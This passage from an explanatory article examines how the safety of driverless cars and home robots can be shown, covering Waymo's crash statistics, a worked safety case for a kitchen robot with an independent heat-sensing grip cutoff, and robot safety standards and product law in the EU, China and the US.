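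The same study shows that a small part of a record can mislead. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles there, and it reports 84 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues' estimate for collisions with cyclists came from three crashes and was consistent with anything from about 60 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

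Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, even with a record of 271 million miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have about six in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in three, that could mean they are twice as safe, but drivers no better than average would also have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Even with no fatal crashes, a company would need about 136 million miles to show that its rate is lower than that of human drivers.

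Most of the results also combine every version of Waymo's software. To show that one new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles on that version without a serious crash. It drives millions of miles a week, so this would take only weeks, but the public would be riding with the new version before the evidence was complete. No maker of home robots has a fleet that could collect that much evidence so quickly.

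Another gap in the evidence concerns new places. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get little snow. In July 2026, according to the company's blog, it was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, which gets plenty of snow, and had begun testing its system in a new model of car. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies. Waymo's record would not have been evidence that Cruise, a rival whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, was safe.

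Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can be safer than the average driver and still not be safe, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Almost half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which empty seats don't affect, show a similar reduction.

In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate based on what human drivers would have done, and it assumes one injured person per crash. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, more cautiously called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

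A maker of home robots could not yet make a comparison like this, even with a very large fleet. Hospitals count children with burns, but nobody records how many hours people spend carrying hot pans near children, so there is no human rate to compare against. The robots' own rate would be missing too. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate crash rates, and Teoh and colleagues want the government to require such figures from every company, by month and location. For home robots, the equivalent would be hours of work near people, with hours near children counted separately.

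### A safety case for the kitchen robot

Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash record, to help decide whether the version is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company says it lists the possible hazards, sets a standard that the system must meet for each, and checks the evidence against that standard. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

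A safety case can make rare harm provable by dividing it into events that are common enough to test. Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot wants to claim that the robot will seriously burn someone less than once in 100 million hours. A direct trial would take 300 million clean hours. The maker could instead build its argument in four parts:

1. **A limit on use.** The robot may not carry hot loads, and it stays away from the hob. It could still pick up a hot pan that somebody has left on the table.
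2. **Tests of the model.** In 3,000 hours of trials in unfamiliar kitchens, the VLA never reaches for a hot pan. The maker can then claim that this happens less than once in 1,000 hours.
3. **An independent safety layer.** An infrared thermometer in the gripper feeds a simple circuit that keeps the fingers from closing on anything above 50°C. A test rig presents 30,000 hot objects and the circuit blocks every one, so it misses fewer than one in 10,000. At ten seconds per object, this takes about three and a half days.
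4. **Monitoring after release.** The robot records every grip that the circuit blocks, and the maker withdraws any update that makes these records much more frequent.

Multiplying the results of the second and third parts gives a rate of one hot pan lifted per 10 million hours. If at most one such lift in ten ends in a serious burn, the robot meets the target. The maker has needed only 3,000 hours of trials and a few days on a test rig, instead of 300 million hours of trials.

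That saving depends on an assumption that may be wrong. An infrared thermometer shows polished metal as far cooler than it is. Suppose one in ten of the pans that the VLA wrongly reaches for is polished steel, and the thermometer misses half of those. The robot would then lift a hot pan once in 20,000 hours, 500 times as often as the maker claimed. A rig that tested only black frying pans would not reveal this. A reviewer should ask what was tested on the rig and whether anything could make both the model and the thermometer fail.

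Monitoring may let the maker find such errors before anyone gets burned. If the VLA reaches for a hot pan once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots would record about eight blocked grips a day. A rise to 40 after an update would be obvious by the next morning. A sudden fall to zero should also worry the maker, because the thermometer may have stopped working. Failure detectors inside the VLA could add warnings, but they perform too poorly on unfamiliar tasks for the argument to depend on them.

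After replacing the VLA, the maker has to repeat the 3,000 hours in kitchens, but not the thermometer tests, as long as the new model cannot change the circuit.

A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. A thermometer can't detect bleach in a lemonade bottle, for example, so that hazard needs a separate argument, probably with weaker evidence. A maker that wants to ship its product also has a motive not to look too hard for hazards. To address this conflict of interest, UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for an assessment by somebody independent of the people who built the system. Like most standards that apply to robots, it is voluntary.

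### What a maker must do before selling a robot

A standard is a document in which a committee of experts agrees on requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main ones for robots, but it does not inspect or approve products. Makers follow them because a customer, an insurer or a law expects it. The rules differ in how much they ask for before a sale:

| Rule | Status in 2026 | Approval before sale | Who checks | Learned behaviour and updates |
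|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | No | Maker, or a certifier it hires | Safety functions need a stated reliability |
| ISO 13482, personal-care robots | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in June | No | Maker, or a certifier it hires | Wrong decisions count as a hazard, with no pass mark |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Committee draft in June | No | Maker, or a certifier it hires | Not final |
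| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Only for some learned safety functions | Maker, or an outside body for those functions | Limits on behaviour, and logs of decisions and versions |
| EU AI Act | Product duties postponed to August 2028 | No separate approval for machinery | As for the Machinery Regulation | Requirements to move into the Machinery Regulation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December | No | Courts, after harm | Maker answers for updates and later learning |
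| Chinese product rules | Humanoid standards in development | Only for listed types of product | Certifiers, then market regulators | Left to individual standards |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | In force | No, for most products | Maker, then a federal agency | No special rules |

### Standards for factories, homes and walking robots

ISO 10218 is the most mature of these standards. ISO (2025) published the current edition of its first part in February 2025 and limits it to robots in industrial environments. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes nearly eight years of work on the first major revision since 2011. Functional safety concerns how reliably a protective device, such as an emergency stop, works.

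Engineers grade that reliability, and a common grade for industrial robots, performance level d, allows between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million hours. They calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the switches and chips and from how the circuit combines them, rather than by running a robot for millions of hours. They have no such failure rates for a VLA, which is a practical reason to keep the protective stop outside it.

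ISO 13482 applies more closely to home robots. When ISO (2014) published it, ISO noted that there was no complete, internationally recognised data on pain and injury limits for collisions. By June 2026, a final draft of the replacement was in formal approval. The draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact, and adds information on functional safety.

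Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so measuring the robot alone cannot establish safety. For example, a child who learns that the robot always stops for her may start running at it for fun, which a stopping test with a dummy would not reveal. Lee says related guidance covers hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions by the robot, but the standard has no binding pass criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

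A companion report to the 2014 standard describes test methods for physical hazards. But according to BSI, the British standards body, the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. This makes sense for products as different as a walking aid and a humanoid, but it means two robots can both follow the standard after quite different tests. A buyer should therefore ask which tests the maker ran.

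Lee also objects that the committees do not systematically include the people most affected, especially older adults. Someone has to decide whose walking speed and reactions count as normal, and a robot tuned to healthy adults may not suit a person with a walking frame. His objection is a reason to collect separate evidence about each group of users. The new standard can still be useful, because even a modest common standard gives buyers and courts something to compare a robot with.

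Neither standard was written to address how a humanoid balances. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility Robotics, said at a trade show in 2025 that existing standards did not cover humanoids and that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people. She explained that ordinary mobile robots stay safe by never touching anything, but a humanoid is useful only because it touches things (Tech Briefs, 2025).

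ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap, but only for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. In June 2026, ISO was consulting its members on a committee draft, with more rounds of review to follow, and gave no publication date. The 2028 date that some sources cite appears to be an estimate. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a robot-parts supplier in the working group, says development started in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Standards often take longer than planned. ISO 10218, for example, took eight years.

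Even if the new standard is published on time, it would not cover a humanoid in a kitchen, because ISO lists household robots as an example of non-industrial use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, which seem to include hot oil. A separate second part will deal with installing balancing robots for particular jobs. ISO has another working draft, at an even earlier stage, of requirements common to industrial and service robots. It is written to allow for service robot users of any age or ability.

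All these standards rely on risk assessment, so a maker that installs a new model should revise the assessment. But a standard alone gives no outsider the power to stop the update.

### The European Union

EU law goes further, although it too leaves most checking to the maker. Under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, the makers of most machines assess their own products, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. National authorities can inspect products on sale and order their withdrawal.

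The exception applies to safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For these, the maker must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. It is arguable whether that wording covers a network that stops learning before the sale. If it does, a maker that relied on a learned model to detect the child would need outside approval for that function, while one that used a laser scanner and a simple circuit could assess the robot itself. The regulation therefore gives makers a commercial reason to build an independent safety layer.

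It also sets requirements for learned and autonomous behaviour. The control system may not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data on its safety software's decisions, which the maker keeps for a year, and keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. Defining the task is much harder for a robot that accepts any spoken order than for one that sorts parcels, so the maker may have to publish a list of permitted chores, much as 1X does when it blocks cooking.

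An update has legal consequences when it is a substantial modification. This is a change, including one to software, that the manufacturer did not plan for and that creates or increases a danger and calls for new protective measures. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. A manufacturer that foresaw monthly updates in its original assessment may avoid this, but only if the assessment covered what the updates can change.

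It is unclear which home robots the regulation covers. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. This exclusion applies to robot vacuum cleaners, and a maker might argue that it also applies to a humanoid that folds laundry. The electrical and radio rules also mostly let makers assess their own products, but they lack the regulation's new requirements for learned behaviour.

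The AI Act would have added a second set of duties for machines whose safety depends on AI, but the EU changed this in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards.

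According to the law firm Cooley, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, so its makers need only follow the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says an amendment to that regulation will bring the requirements back by 2 August 2028. Machinery makers should not need two separate assessments. For other products that remain directly under the Act, the text from the Council of the EU lets the European Commission limit duties that existing product law already covers equally well.

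This sensibly avoids duplicate paperwork, but it leaves a gap of about a year and a half. A robot sold in mid-2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's few requirements for learned behaviour, while the AI Act's more detailed requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight, may not yet apply to it.

The new Product Liability Directive applies after an accident. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, so the supplier of a robot's model can be liable too.

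The directive also makes it easier to bring a case against the maker of a complicated robot. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. At least in Europe, this reduces the problem Koopman raised about the cost of proving a product defect.

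The law explicitly covers learning and updates. A court considers how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. A maker that kept poor records of near misses would find the defence harder to use, because better records might have revealed the defect.

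### China and the United States

China, where most humanoids sold so far come from, has both mandatory and recommended national standards. Makers must get official certification before selling the types of product on a government list. A separate certification mark for robots is voluntary. In early 2026, a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for humanoids, with a part on safety and ethics. The framework sets out which standards the country needs, but a maker's obligations depend on each standard's text and legal status.

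China's register of humanoids could help with recalls if it identifies each robot and its maker, because authorities could then trace the robots affected by a fault. But registering a robot does not test it. To help estimate injury rates, a register would also have to record working hours, software versions and accidents.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act does not require general approval before sale. Some products must meet federal safety rules, and children's products must be tested by an outside laboratory, but no federal safety rule is specific to household humanoids. A maker can pay a laboratory to test its robot against a voluntary standard. The FCC must authorise the robot's radio equipment, but that authorisation does not cover whether the robot can burn or crush somebody.

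The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, acts mainly once a product is on sale. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency can seek a recall, and injured people can sue under state law. All of this can apply whether the defect comes from a faulty part or a retrained model.

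These duties give American makers a reason to monitor their robots, but they produce much less public evidence than the crash reports for driverless cars do. Companies do not have to publish how long their robots operate, and the law restricts what the agency may disclose from their reports.
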